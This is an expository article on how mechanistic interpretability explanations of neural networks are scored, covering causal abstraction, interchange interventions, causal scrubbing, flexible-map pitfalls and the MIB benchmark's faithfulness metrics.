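# Scoring Mechanistic Explanations of Neural Networks on Hidden Tests

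## What is submitted, and what does the scorer do with it?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Its results are mechanistic explanations, or claims about which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour and what each part computes. Nobody knows these parts in advance, because engineers design only the training process, which then shapes the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the research into three steps: splitting the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it. By the paper's definition, people understand a network's decisions when they can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

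A program, called the scorer, can carry out the testing step. It takes an explanation, called the submission, and returns a number that should reflect how well the explanation matches what the network does.

### Inside a network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies incoming values by. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers each stage produces for a particular input, so they change with the input.

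The simplest stage is a layer of a multilayer perceptron, or MLP:

$$h^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{(\ell)}\, h^{(\ell-1)}\right)$$

Here $h^{(\ell-1)}$ is the list of activations entering layer $\ell$, $W^{(\ell)}$ is a grid of weights, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. The formula contains all the mathematics, but it involves too many numbers for a person to follow. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, printed the weights of small networks that play Atari games, with one line for each input, and each network came to 13,586 numbers.

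Most language models are transformers, which combine MLP layers with attention heads. A transformer treats text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate list of activations at each position in the row. An MLP layer works on one position at a time, while an attention head moves information between positions. For every pair of positions the head computes how strongly one draws on the other. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, write the result as a grid:

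$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The head computes the queries $Q$ and the keys $K$ from the activations at each position, and $d_k$ is the length of one key. Softmax turns each row of the grid into positive numbers that add up to 1. This query–key part of the head determines where it attends, while a second part, which Kundu calls the output–value circuit, determines what it writes.

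A component is a part of a network that a researcher can examine or alter separately, usually an attention head or an MLP layer. A circuit is the subset of components, with the connections between them, that supposedly produces some behaviour. The best-known example concerns sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a competent model completes with "Mary". In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) cite a circuit for this task made up of 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model.

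Researchers test such claims by ablation. They remove a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input. If the answer changes, the component mattered. To test a whole circuit, they ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour remains.

### One sum, two explanations

A network that adds three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ is about the smallest case in which scoring becomes difficult. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce its method. The hypothesis is that one internal site (say, the output of a certain layer at a certain position) stores $a+b$, and that the network adds $c$ later. A rival explanation is that the same site stores $b+c$ and the network adds $a$ later. Both give the same total, so the task alone gives no reason to prefer either. *Combining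 Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), which has GPT-2 small add three numbers between 1 and 10, distinguishes five possible states of a layer: the three numbers are still separate, one of the three possible pairs has been summed (three states), or all three numbers have been summed.

Both explanations predict every ordinary output correctly, since $(a+b)+c = a+(b+c)$. With numbers from 1 to 10, there are only 1,000 possible inputs. A scorer could compare each explanation's predictions with the network's outputs on all of them and give both explanations full marks, although they describe different mechanisms. Adding test cases or keeping them secret would not distinguish the two explanations.

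The scorer has to change the value at the site and see what happens to the sum. It can do this with an interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input while setting a chosen internal value to what it was on another. Training a small predictor (a probe) to recover $a+b$ from the activations at the site isn't enough, because a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses $a+b$. Geiger and colleagues construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no part in producing the output.

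### What the author hands in

Submissions come in four kinds, and they differ a good deal in how much the author claims.

A circuit is a list of components or connections in the network. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark, has a circuit track that accepts either an importance score for every component or connection, from which the scorer can build circuits itself, or nine ready-made circuits of different sizes, the smallest with at most 0.1% of the network's connections. A circuit's author claims that the rest of the network is irrelevant to the behaviour, but makes no claim about what the listed parts compute. In the three-number case, a list of components would probably be the same under both explanations. A list of connections might differ, because nothing about $c$ needs to reach the site if the site stores $a+b$.

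A featuriser with a location is a narrower claim about one variable. Networks often spread a variable over many activations, so the author supplies a function, the featuriser, that rewrites the activations at some site in new coordinates, for instance by rotating them. The author also states which of the new coordinates hold the variable. Mueller and colleagues ask for Python scripts containing the function and a rule that picks the token positions. The function must be invertible because the scorer edits the new coordinates and then converts them back into activations for the rest of the network. In the example, the author might claim that the first coordinate after rotation holds $a+b$. If so, changing this coordinate should alter the output exactly as changing $a+b$ would. In MIB the organisers specify the algorithm that the network supposedly follows, and the author only locates its variables.

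People usually expect an explanation to be text. In the benchmark of Khan and colleagues, which covers 163 components in 84 small transformers, the person writing the explanation gives each component one of five role tags and a short note, then describes the task of the whole circuit. For a transformer that computes the running fraction of tokens that are the letter x, the correct tags include "indicator" for an MLP in the first layer and "aggregator" for an attention head in the second. How much the writer claims depends on the wording. For example, "This layer combines two of the numbers" is true under both explanations of the sum. Hayes and colleagues add that nobody can put a sentence into the network in place of the component it describes.

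They prefer programs for this reason. Each program is a Python function that takes the input text and returns the attention grid that a particular head should produce. It gives a definite value for every input, including inputs its writer never saw, and the scorer can replace the head with it. A precise program isn't necessarily mechanistic, though. A function that returns $a+b+c$ correctly predicts every output of the adding network but contains no claim about how the network computes it.

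The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* announces a 2026 contest for a more ambitious sort of program, an algorithm that takes the weights of any network of a given shape and estimates the network's average output over random inputs. The organisers expect the best entries to be mechanistic estimates, deduced from the weights without sampling outputs, but the rules allow sampling too. Each entrant claims that a procedure will work on networks that do not exist yet, rather than making a claim about one particular network.

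### Why a program does the scoring

For years people wrote explanations by hand and other people judged them, but AI agents now write them too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 that forms hypotheses about attention heads and MLP layers and designs its own experiments. The agent made 6,382 calls to its experimental tools over repeated analyses of six circuits, or about 14 per component analysis. Haklay and colleagues note that human judgement is often the gold standard for explanations but is impractical at this scale.

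Hayes and colleagues obtained their 1,664 programs, one for every attention head in four language models, for about $150 in fees, but one person would need about seven working weeks to check them at ten minutes each.

Explanations that are easy to produce are a bigger problem because wrong ones can look right. Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small language networks, one trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Latin letters, and one on English. In all 15 runs, the model's answer included the attention head that Kundu had measured to be copying text. It also named English as the training language every time, which was true of only one of the three networks. A reader who had confirmed the first answer would have had good reason to trust the second.

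### From submission to score

The scorer first freezes the submission so its author cannot adjust it to the test cases. AIcrowd, the platform that hosts the estimation contest, requires each team to submit its code and all precomputed tables in a single archive. The code then runs in an isolated environment without network access.

The scorer next derives predictions from the submission. If the submission is a program, the scorer runs it. For a circuit, the prediction is that the network will behave as before when the scorer ablates everything else. For a featuriser, it is the output that the hypothesised algorithm gives when its variable is set to another value. Text needs an extra step. Often, another large language model, called the LLM judge, turns the text into a prediction or compares it with an answer key that records the correct mechanism.

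Then the scorer runs the real network, or an altered copy of it, on cases that were not used to write the explanation. Hayes and colleagues do both. They record the attention grid that a head produces on held-out stories and compare it cell by cell with the grid that the program returns. The score, called intersection over union, is the sum of the smaller value in each cell divided by the sum of the larger value in each cell. It is 1 when the grids are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. When Hayes and colleagues picked the best-fitting program for each head from all those generated for that model, the average score was 69% for GPT-2 small and 79% for the larger Llama-3B. They then replace the attention of whole groups of heads with the programs' output and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text.

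A number of this kind means little without something to compare it with. In TinyLlama-1.1B, another of the four models, replacing heads with programs did no less damage than setting the same heads to zero, until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues suspect that the heads they replaced first contribute almost nothing. Even if they do, not every program is a harmless substitute, since programs of the wrong type did enormous damage within the first tenth of the heads. A comparison with only those wrong programs would have missed that the programs being tested were at first no better than zeros. For circuits, the natural control is a random circuit. *MechRL* (2026), which uses reinforcement-learning agents to search for circuits, swaps each discovered circuit for a random one of the same size to check that the score depends on the particular connections and not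 just their number.

Finally, the scorer combines the scores from all the cases into one number. The organisers must decide beforehand how to handle a submission that crashes. If a submission crashes on one network, AIcrowd's grader enters a prediction of all zeros for that network and continues with the rest.

### Which cases the author can see

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues split the cases for each task into four sets. Submitters look for their explanation on the training set and use the validation set to choose settings and compare versions. They can use the public test set to estimate quickly how well they are doing. Only the scorer can see the hidden (in MIB, "private") test set, and results on it determine the state of the art.

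For two-digit addition, the four sets hold 34,400, 4,920, 1,000 and 1,000 questions. For a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, they hold 110, 50, 50 and 50, so a single hidden question changes the percentage score by two points. In the task with Mary and John, the hidden set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public training and test sets, so a circuit that handles only familiar names will do badly on it.

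A set is a test set only if nobody uses it to choose anything. Hayes and colleagues let their language model revise each program once and keep whichever version scores higher on held-out text. That text therefore serves as a validation set, even though the program's writer never saw it. The organisers of the estimation contest guard against the same problem on a larger scale. Teams can watch a public leaderboard while they work, but each must name one final entry before the deadline. The organisers rank these entries only on new networks, generated from a random seed that they did not use while the contest was open.

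## When is an explanation of a mechanism faithful?

Before organisers choose hidden cases, they have to decide what an explanation must get right. Researchers call this faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches the computation the network performs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues argue in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that faithfulness comes in degrees and that the right measure depends on the use. Someone concerned with safety, for example, might need an explanation to be perfectly faithful on certain inputs but only roughly faithful on others.

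### Matching outputs and matching the computation

LIME, a popular method for explaining classifiers, produces explanations that can predict a network's outputs well without describing anything inside it. It fits a simple, readable model to the network's outputs on inputs close to the one being explained. Its measure of fidelity is the average distance between the two models' outputs on those inputs. As Geiger and colleagues point out, two networks that behave identically get the same LIME explanation even if their insides differ. This rules LIME out as a source of mechanistic explanations, since networks with different insides need different mechanistic explanations, though people present it as an advantage of the method.

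Looking inside the network isn't enough either. A probe can find information that the network never uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. An ablation can show that a component matters, but the same change in output may fit several accounts of what the component does. The change also depends on how the rest of the network reacts. When researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input.

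Neuroscientists have met the same problem. Briefly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain immediately impairs the bird's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Someone who did only the first experiment might conclude that the region produces the song. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a component supposedly performs, then deriving which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should not.

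### Sufficient, complete and minimal

Researchers divide the faithfulness of a circuit into three parts. A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour persists when the scorer ablates everything outside it. It is complete if it contains every component that takes part in the behaviour, including backups that do little until another component fails and components that make the right answer less likely. It is minimal if removing any part of it harms the behaviour.

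Suppose that two heads each copy the name "Mary" to the output and that either is enough. A circuit with only one of them is sufficient and minimal but incomplete, and a researcher relying on it would wrongly expect the behaviour to stop when that head is ablated in the full network. A circuit with both heads is complete but no longer minimal. So in a network with backups, no circuit meets all three definitions in this simple form.

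The network that completes the sentence about Mary and John contains "negative name mover" heads, which make the correct name less likely. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses them as an example of parts that suppress a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply. On sentences where the rule does apply, they only make the network's answers worse. A circuit that leaves them out can therefore easily pass a test of sufficiency while missing part of the mechanism, and the explanation's author may overestimate how much the remaining heads contribute in the real network.

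Published circuits also contain parts that they don't need. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns criteria of this kind into statistical tests and applies them to six circuits from the literature. One of them, a circuit for completing code documentation, passed the minimality test. But for two of the six, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well the circuit approximated the model.

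Of these properties, completeness takes the most work to check. A scorer can test sufficiency with one ablation per case, but to find hidden backups it has to remove many combinations of parts. Confirming all three properties still doesn't establish what the circuit's parts compute.

### An algorithm and a map

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of what it means for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. Geiger and colleagues treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from the others. The network is the low-level model $\mathcal{L}$, whose variables are inputs, activations and outputs. The algorithm is the high-level model $\mathcal{H}$, which has a few variables that a person can name.

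An alignment connects the two models. It assigns each variable of the algorithm a set of variables in the network. These sets cannot overlap, and the alignment ignores any network variables left over. It also maps the values of each set to values of the corresponding variable in the algorithm. For example, one pattern of activations might mean "true" and another "false".

Together, these choices give a function $\tau$ that translates a whole state of the network into a state of the algorithm. They also give a function $\omega$ that translates interventions, because setting certain activations amounts to setting the variable that they stand for. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that has a translation,

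$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network under the intervention, and $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the resulting values of all the variables. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about four shapes. The answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two do too, or if neither pair matches. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for each pair. They wrote the weights of a small network by hand so that four neurons in its first hidden layer stand for the first pair and another four for the second.

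Given a triangle, a triangle, a triangle and a square, the network returns "false" because only the first pair matches. We then replace the values of the four neurons for the first pair with the values they take on a square and three triangles, where the first pair does not match. The algorithm now has two mismatches and returns "true", so the network must also return "true" if the explanation is faithful.

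With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of inputs for swapping one variable and 531,441 for swapping both from separate inputs. Geiger and colleagues supply code that verifies the equation for this network.

By design, the alignment ignores some activations, groups others together and treats many different patterns as the same value. Getting the explanation right includes choosing how much detail to discard, as an example that Geiger and colleagues borrow from philosophy suggests. If a bird pecks at anything red, "crimson makes it peck" is a poor explanation because scarlet would also make it peck.

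An algorithm can also fail outright under the theory. Suppose two inputs produce exactly the same activations at a site, but the algorithm gives the corresponding variable a different value for each. No map can translate the same activations into both values, so the alignment is wrong.

### Swapping values in the adding network

In practice, researchers test an alignment with interchange interventions, which many papers call activation patching. Suppose that the adding network runs on $(1,2,3)$, the base input, and that the new value at the site comes from $(4,5,7)$, the source input. The new total depends on what the site stores:

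| The site stores | Total after the swap |
|---|---|
| $a+b$ | $4+5+3=12$ |
| $b+c$ | $1+5+7=13$ |
| $a+c$ | $4+2+7=13$ |
| $a+b+c$ | $4+5+7=16$ |

A total of 12 therefore supports $a+b$ and counts against the other three. A total of 13 would leave two candidates, and the scorer would need another pair of inputs to separate them. The choice of pairs matters a good deal. Geiger and colleagues introduced the method using the source input $(4,5,6)$ with the same base. The predicted total for $a+b$ is still 12, but the total for $b+c$ is also 12 ($1+5+6$), so that swap cannot tell the two apart.

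Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{\mathrm{out}(\tau(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{out}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big\}\Big]$$

The expression in braces equals 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't, and $P$ is the distribution from which the scorer draws its swaps. If the base and the source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. Both explanations of the sum would then score 100%.

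If the scorer instead draws both inputs at random from the numbers 1 to 10, the two explanations make the same prediction only when $a$ and $c$ change by the same amount. This happens in 6.7% of cases, so an author who claimed $b+c$ for a network that stores $a+b$ would get that score.

IIA is one of a family of measures that differ in how they compare two states, which interventions they draw and how they combine the results. IIA compares only the final outputs and averages the results. Taking the largest disagreement instead would suit someone who needs an explanation without exceptions.

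A high IIA is not enough evidence that the network has already added $a$ and $b$ at the site. If the site holds $a$ and $b$ side by side and the network adds them later, the swap still gives $4+5+3=12$. Under the theory, the algorithm still counts as an abstraction, because the alignment translates the pair $(4,5)$ into the value 9.

The method can distinguish networks that have learned a task from networks that haven't. Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to classify whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, using sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not". The correct labels come from a tree-shaped algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. On a difficult test set, a network based on BERT, an early transformer, was right 88% of the time, while an LSTM, an older type of network, was right 46% of the time. Interchange interventions showed that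 the BERT network partly followed the tree, but revealed no such structure in the LSTM.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention is usually meant to change the output in a predicted way. Causal scrubbing instead makes every change that should have no effect if the hypothesis is true, then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

The researcher gives the program a graph of the network's computation, a smaller graph of the supposed algorithm, and a list of which part of the network corresponds to which variable.

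1. It draws a reference input from the data.
2. It starts at the output and looks at each part of the network that feeds into it.
3. If a part corresponds to a variable, the program draws another input on which that variable has the same value as on the reference input. The part's activation will come from this new input.
4. If a part corresponds to nothing, the program takes its activation from an input drawn entirely at random. All such parts that feed into the same place share one random input. Otherwise the result would depend on how finely the researcher had divided up the graph.
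5. It repeats the procedure for whatever feeds into each part that has a role, until it reaches the input.
6. It computes the output from this patchwork of activations, records the performance and averages over many reference inputs.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the site in the adding network stores $a+b$. For the reference input $(1,2,3)$, the program may replace the site's activation with the one from $(2,1,9)$, because $a+b$ is 3 in both. If the hypothesis is right, the total is still 6. If the site actually stores $b+c$, it now contributes 10 instead of 5, and the total is wrong.

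Redwood Research prefers this kind of resampling to replacing activations with zero or an average. The claim being tested is usually that a component carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network would work just as well without it. A zero or an average can give later components inputs they never normally receive, and performance may then drop for reasons unrelated to the missing information. An activation from another input has all the usual properties except the connection to the current input.

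Redwood applied the procedure to a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the string begins with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing ones, and that a third head checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. The score is 100% if the scrubbed network does as well as the original and 0% if it does as badly as the original with shuffled labels. The hypothesis scored 88% with a detailed account of where the first two heads get their information, 84% with a detailed account of the third head instead, and 72% with both.

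The score drops because a more specific hypothesis allows more swaps. Testing the most detailed version combines activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. The hypothesis that everything matters allows no swaps and scores 100%, although it explains nothing, so ranking submissions by this score alone would favor vague hypotheses.

In a second experiment, causal scrubbing showed that a common explanation of "induction" heads was too simple. These heads continue repeated text, so that after "A B … A" they predict "B". According to this explanation, the head compares the current token with the token before each earlier position and, where they match, copies the token that followed. For a two-layer model, this explanation recovered only 35% of the performance. Redwood raised that to 86% by revising the explanation to let the head compare runs of three tokens, let more information from the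 first layer reach it, and treat three first-layer heads as a special case.

It is unclear how good a score of 86% is. In a later comment on the post, one author wrote that he had been substantially mistaken to think he knew how to interpret these numbers, and that he would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored around 95%. He also came to doubt that anyone would produce very faithful explanations of networks beyond toy models. Redwood stopped its interpretability work some months after the project. Another commenter replied that explanations of small networks doing modular arithmetic had held up quite well under a home-made version of the test.

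### False hypotheses that causal scrubbing accepts

Redwood's own account of the method includes several ways in which a wrong or incomplete hypothesis can pass.

The algorithm uses a variable's values only to sort inputs into groups, so every hypothesis that produces the same groups gets the same score. In the adding network, for example, "the site stores $a+b$" and "the site stores twice $a+b$" permit the same swaps.

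The same limitation is more serious when two features always occur together in the data. If every sentence that mentions a doctor also mentions a hospital, a researcher can mistake a detector of doctors for a detector of hospitals without losing any points. Even if the correlation is strong but imperfect, the mistake will barely lower the score under causal scrubbing. The scorer needs cases in which one feature occurs without the other, so more data of the same kind won't help.

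Hypotheses that leave out inhibitory parts, such as the negative name movers, can also pass causal scrubbing. The method replaces the activations of these parts with activations from random inputs, so they no longer suppress the behaviour on the tested cases. The rest of the circuit then appears to account for the whole behaviour, which gives the researcher no reason to look for missing parts.

A less obvious failure is that a hypothesis can score higher under causal scrubbing because it overlooks a correlation. Suppose two components have correlated outputs, and the correlation makes their sum vary in ways that hurt the network. Causal scrubbing draws the two outputs from different inputs, which breaks the correlation and makes the sum steadier. The scrubbed network then performs better, which raises the hypothesis's score.

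Causal scrubbing cannot test some hypotheses, true or false, because the data contain no suitable inputs to swap in. Redwood gives the example of a text with a particular first name at three particular positions and a particular surname right after each. There is probably only one such text on the web. Causal scrubbing also requires exact agreement, so it cannot swap in an input on which a continuous variable has nearly the same value.

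To counter the false hypotheses, Redwood suggests an adversary who may make a submitted hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes its score most. An author who left out the inhibitory heads would then lose points when the adversary added them. But the adversary first has to find the omission, which may be as hard as the original research.

### Can any algorithm fit any network?

Early tests of causal abstraction required researchers to guess where in the network a variable was. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, since a wrong guess can miss a structure that is there. Distributed alignment search instead trains a rotation of the activations until swapping certain rotated coordinates produces the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The rotation is a featuriser in the sense of the previous section. When Geiger and colleagues trained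 the network for the four shapes instead of writing its weights by hand, the weights showed no sign of the algorithm, but this search found a rotation under which the algorithm fitted.

A rotation is a modest kind of map, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires such modesty. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They prove that under five assumptions a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network:

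1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are. The network then uses only a countable part of its space of activations, and the rest is free.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.
3. At every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output. This can fail in theory, because the last stage of a language model may be too narrow to produce every word, but it seems to hold in practice.
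4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Such a map can make a false explanation of the adding network look faithful. Suppose the network computes $b+c$ first, but someone claims that it computes $a+b$ first. Each input produces a different pattern of activations in the layer, so the map can use the pattern to identify the input, put $a+b$ in one new coordinate, and encode the whole input in the others.

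The scorer now runs the network on $(1,2,3)$ and replaces the first coordinate with its value from $(4,5,7)$, which is 9. No input produces a 9 together with the code for $(1,2,3)$, so the map can turn this combination back into any unused activations, including some that make the network output 12. The IIA is 100%, but the map performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

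The second and third assumptions are the doubtful ones, and Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that at least one of them fails in some settings. For instance, a layer that kept only the final total would violate the second. Because a proof that a map exists doesn't mean that anyone could find it, they tried to train such maps.

The first experiment used a small three-layer MLP and a task like the one about shapes, but with lists of numbers. When the map was a rotation, IIA fell sharply in the third layer. A flexible non-linear map gave nearly perfect scores in every layer, so the scores no longer suggested that the variables were in particular layers. The most complex map reached more than 80% even in an untrained network with random weights.

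Sutter and colleagues got more striking results with the Pythia language models, a family of public models of different sizes, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The supposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second of the two people named earlier. Non-linear maps achieved an IIA of 100% in models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with fully trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, although these models cannot do the task. The theorem's fifth assumption excludes such models, so the problem also occurs in practice in cases the proof does not cover.

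The one exception was the claim, in the first task, that the network simply copies its first input and then computes the answer. It stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small for this case, since the information seems to be in the activations. If they are right, even this exception depends on the size of the map and is not evidence about the mechanism.

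### Limiting the map and changing the cases

The most direct reply is to restrict the map. Mueller and colleagues require maps submitted to MIB to be invertible, but that does not help, because all the maps in these experiments are invertible. Restricting the map to rotations works much better. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, the rotation's IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training. The most flexible map's IIA was nearly perfect from the start, long before the model began to learn the task.

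Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to favour rotations, but they cannot justify the preference formally. Rotations sometimes reached a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, so they too may learn some of the task. Rotations can also miss real structure, which is why Geiger and colleagues had argued against building linearity into the theory. They wanted researchers to treat each choice of map as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

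Other researchers have since found that language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. These examples are less of a problem than they seem, because a rotation can still isolate the plane containing a circle. However, a rotation cannot straighten a variable that follows an arbitrary curve through all the coordinates.

A scorer that accepts only rotations will reject some correct explanations of variables with complicated encodings. Accepting any invertible map is worse, because entrants can then get a perfect score for a false explanation by training a large enough map, which makes the ranking worthless. A limit on the map is therefore sensible for a contest, even if nobody can say exactly where it should lie.

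A control network can show whether the limit on a map's flexibility is too loose. Researchers had a similar argument about probes, because a complex probe may memorise an answer that the network never uses. They responded by measuring how much a probe could memorise. Similarly, one could train the same kind of map on a network with random weights and subtract its score from the original map's score. For the most flexible maps in the Pythia experiments, the difference would be close to zero.

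The other main reply is to test the map on cases unlike those used to train it. The proof does not guarantee success on such cases, because it relies on a map that already covers every combination of inputs. An ordinary held-out set is not enough. Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on held-out sentences throughout, and the maps scored well. But IIA was low when the test names were entirely different from the training names. MIB's hidden set for the same task uses unfamiliar names, so it can detect a map that fails in this way.

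## How are circuits and located variables scored?

MIB, the public benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, has one track for circuits and one for located variables. In both, the scorer changes activations inside a language model and records the effect on its answer. The organisers wanted a stable standard because new methods were appearing quickly and were hard to compare. Some of their scoring choices affect which method ranks first.

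### Tasks, models and entries

Both tracks use the same four tasks. In the first, the model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, and in the second, it adds or subtracts numbers of up to two digits. The third consists of multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. Each question includes the answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), so the model only has to find the right letter. The fourth is ARC, a collection of school science questions with an easy and a challenging version. The variable track also includes RAVEL, in which the model names the country, continent or language of a city.

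Participants study GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that the organisers pair a model with a task only if it answers at least 75% of the questions correctly. For the public test set of challenging science questions, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports 464 correct answers out of 586 for Llama-3.1 (79%), 349 for Gemma-2 (60%) and 315 for Qwen-2.5 (54%), so only Llama-3.1 qualifies. The circuit track has twelve model-task pairs, counting addition and subtraction separately.

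Every question has a fixed partner, the counterfactual input, which supplies the replacement activations. For circuits, the partner calls for a different answer.

Teams upload their files to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and paste the link into a form. The organisers' program then scores the files on the hidden test set. BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), a contest, limited each team to two submissions a week and allowed teams to submit files for only some of the models and tasks.

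### How much of the behaviour a circuit preserves

A language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. MIB's measure of behaviour, $m$, is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer that would be right for the counterfactual input. To test a circuit $C$, the scorer runs the model on the original question but replaces every activation outside the circuit with its value on the counterfactual input. Faithfulness is the share of the full network's preference that remains:

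$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $N$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, in which the scorer replaces everything. Suppose the full network scores 4.0 and the empty circuit scores 1.0. A circuit that scores 3.1 has a faithfulness of $(3.1-1.0)/(4.0-1.0) = 0.70$. A circuit that scores 4.6 has a faithfulness of $3.6/3.0 = 1.2$, which means its output favors the right answer more strongly than the full network's does.

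A circuit can easily score above 1 if it leaves out parts of the network that work against the right answer, such as the negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small.

### The same circuit under another ablation

The formula depends on the empty circuit's score, which depends on the ablation. Average activations mostly remove the information that the answer depends on, so the model no longer clearly favours either answer. Counterfactual activations add information that favours the other answer, which usually pushes the empty circuit's score below zero. If that score were −2.0 instead of 1.0, and the circuit still scored 3.1, its faithfulness would rise from 0.70 to $5.1/6.0 = 0.85$. In practice, the circuit's score would change too.

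Miller and colleagues (2024) found that seemingly minor changes in the ablation method considerably altered the faithfulness scores of published circuits. Researchers had ablated whole components or only the connections between them, had replaced activations with averages or with values from other inputs, and had done so at all token positions or only at some. Miller and colleagues concluded that a score reflects these choices as well as the circuit, and that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

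*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, published the same year by Shi and colleagues, introduced the minimality test described in the previous section and also addressed how good a score has to be. One of its tests asks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a given input. Another compares the circuit with random circuits. Circuits built into a network by hand met the strict criteria, while circuits discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

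In 2025, MIB standardised ablation by requiring the scorer to use counterfactual activations, always drawn from the same partner input. It also standardised how to measure size. A component counts as all of its outgoing connections, and part of a component counts as the corresponding fraction of them. Two teams can therefore compare their scores, which they often could not do before. However, these rules do not show that counterfactual ablation is the correct test, and a circuit's score still applies only to that ablation. MIB includes a random baseline but does not require a statistical test.

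### One score for many sizes

Someone who finds circuits has to decide how many connections to keep, and a larger circuit usually has an easier time. MIB therefore measures faithfulness at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the connections, and adds the full network as a tenth. It then combines the results into two areas. The integrated circuit performance ratio, or CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. The integrated circuit–model distance, or CMD, is the area between that curve and 1. Let $F_k$ be the faithfulness at the $k$-th size and $g_k$ the gap between that size and the next. In this notation, the sums that *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* gives for the two areas are:

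$$\mathrm{CPR} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{9} g_k\,\big(F_k + F_{k+1}\big)$$

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{9} g_k\,\big(|F_k - 1| + |F_{k+1} - 1|\big)$$

A high CPR is good, and so is a CMD near 0. The two measures agree about a circuit that falls short and disagree about one that overshoots:

| Circuit's score | Faithfulness | Enters CPR as | Enters CMD as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
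| 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4.6 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.20 |

According to Mueller and colleagues, there are two measures because researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different purposes. Some wanted to find the parts of the network that make it good at a task. For this purpose a circuit at 1.2 is better than one at 1.0, and CPR is the right measure. Others wanted to find the parts that reproduce the network's behavior, including its failures, so they count any deviation from 1 as an error. A mechanistic explanation is meant to serve the second purpose, so CMD is closer to faithfulness as researchers usually define it.

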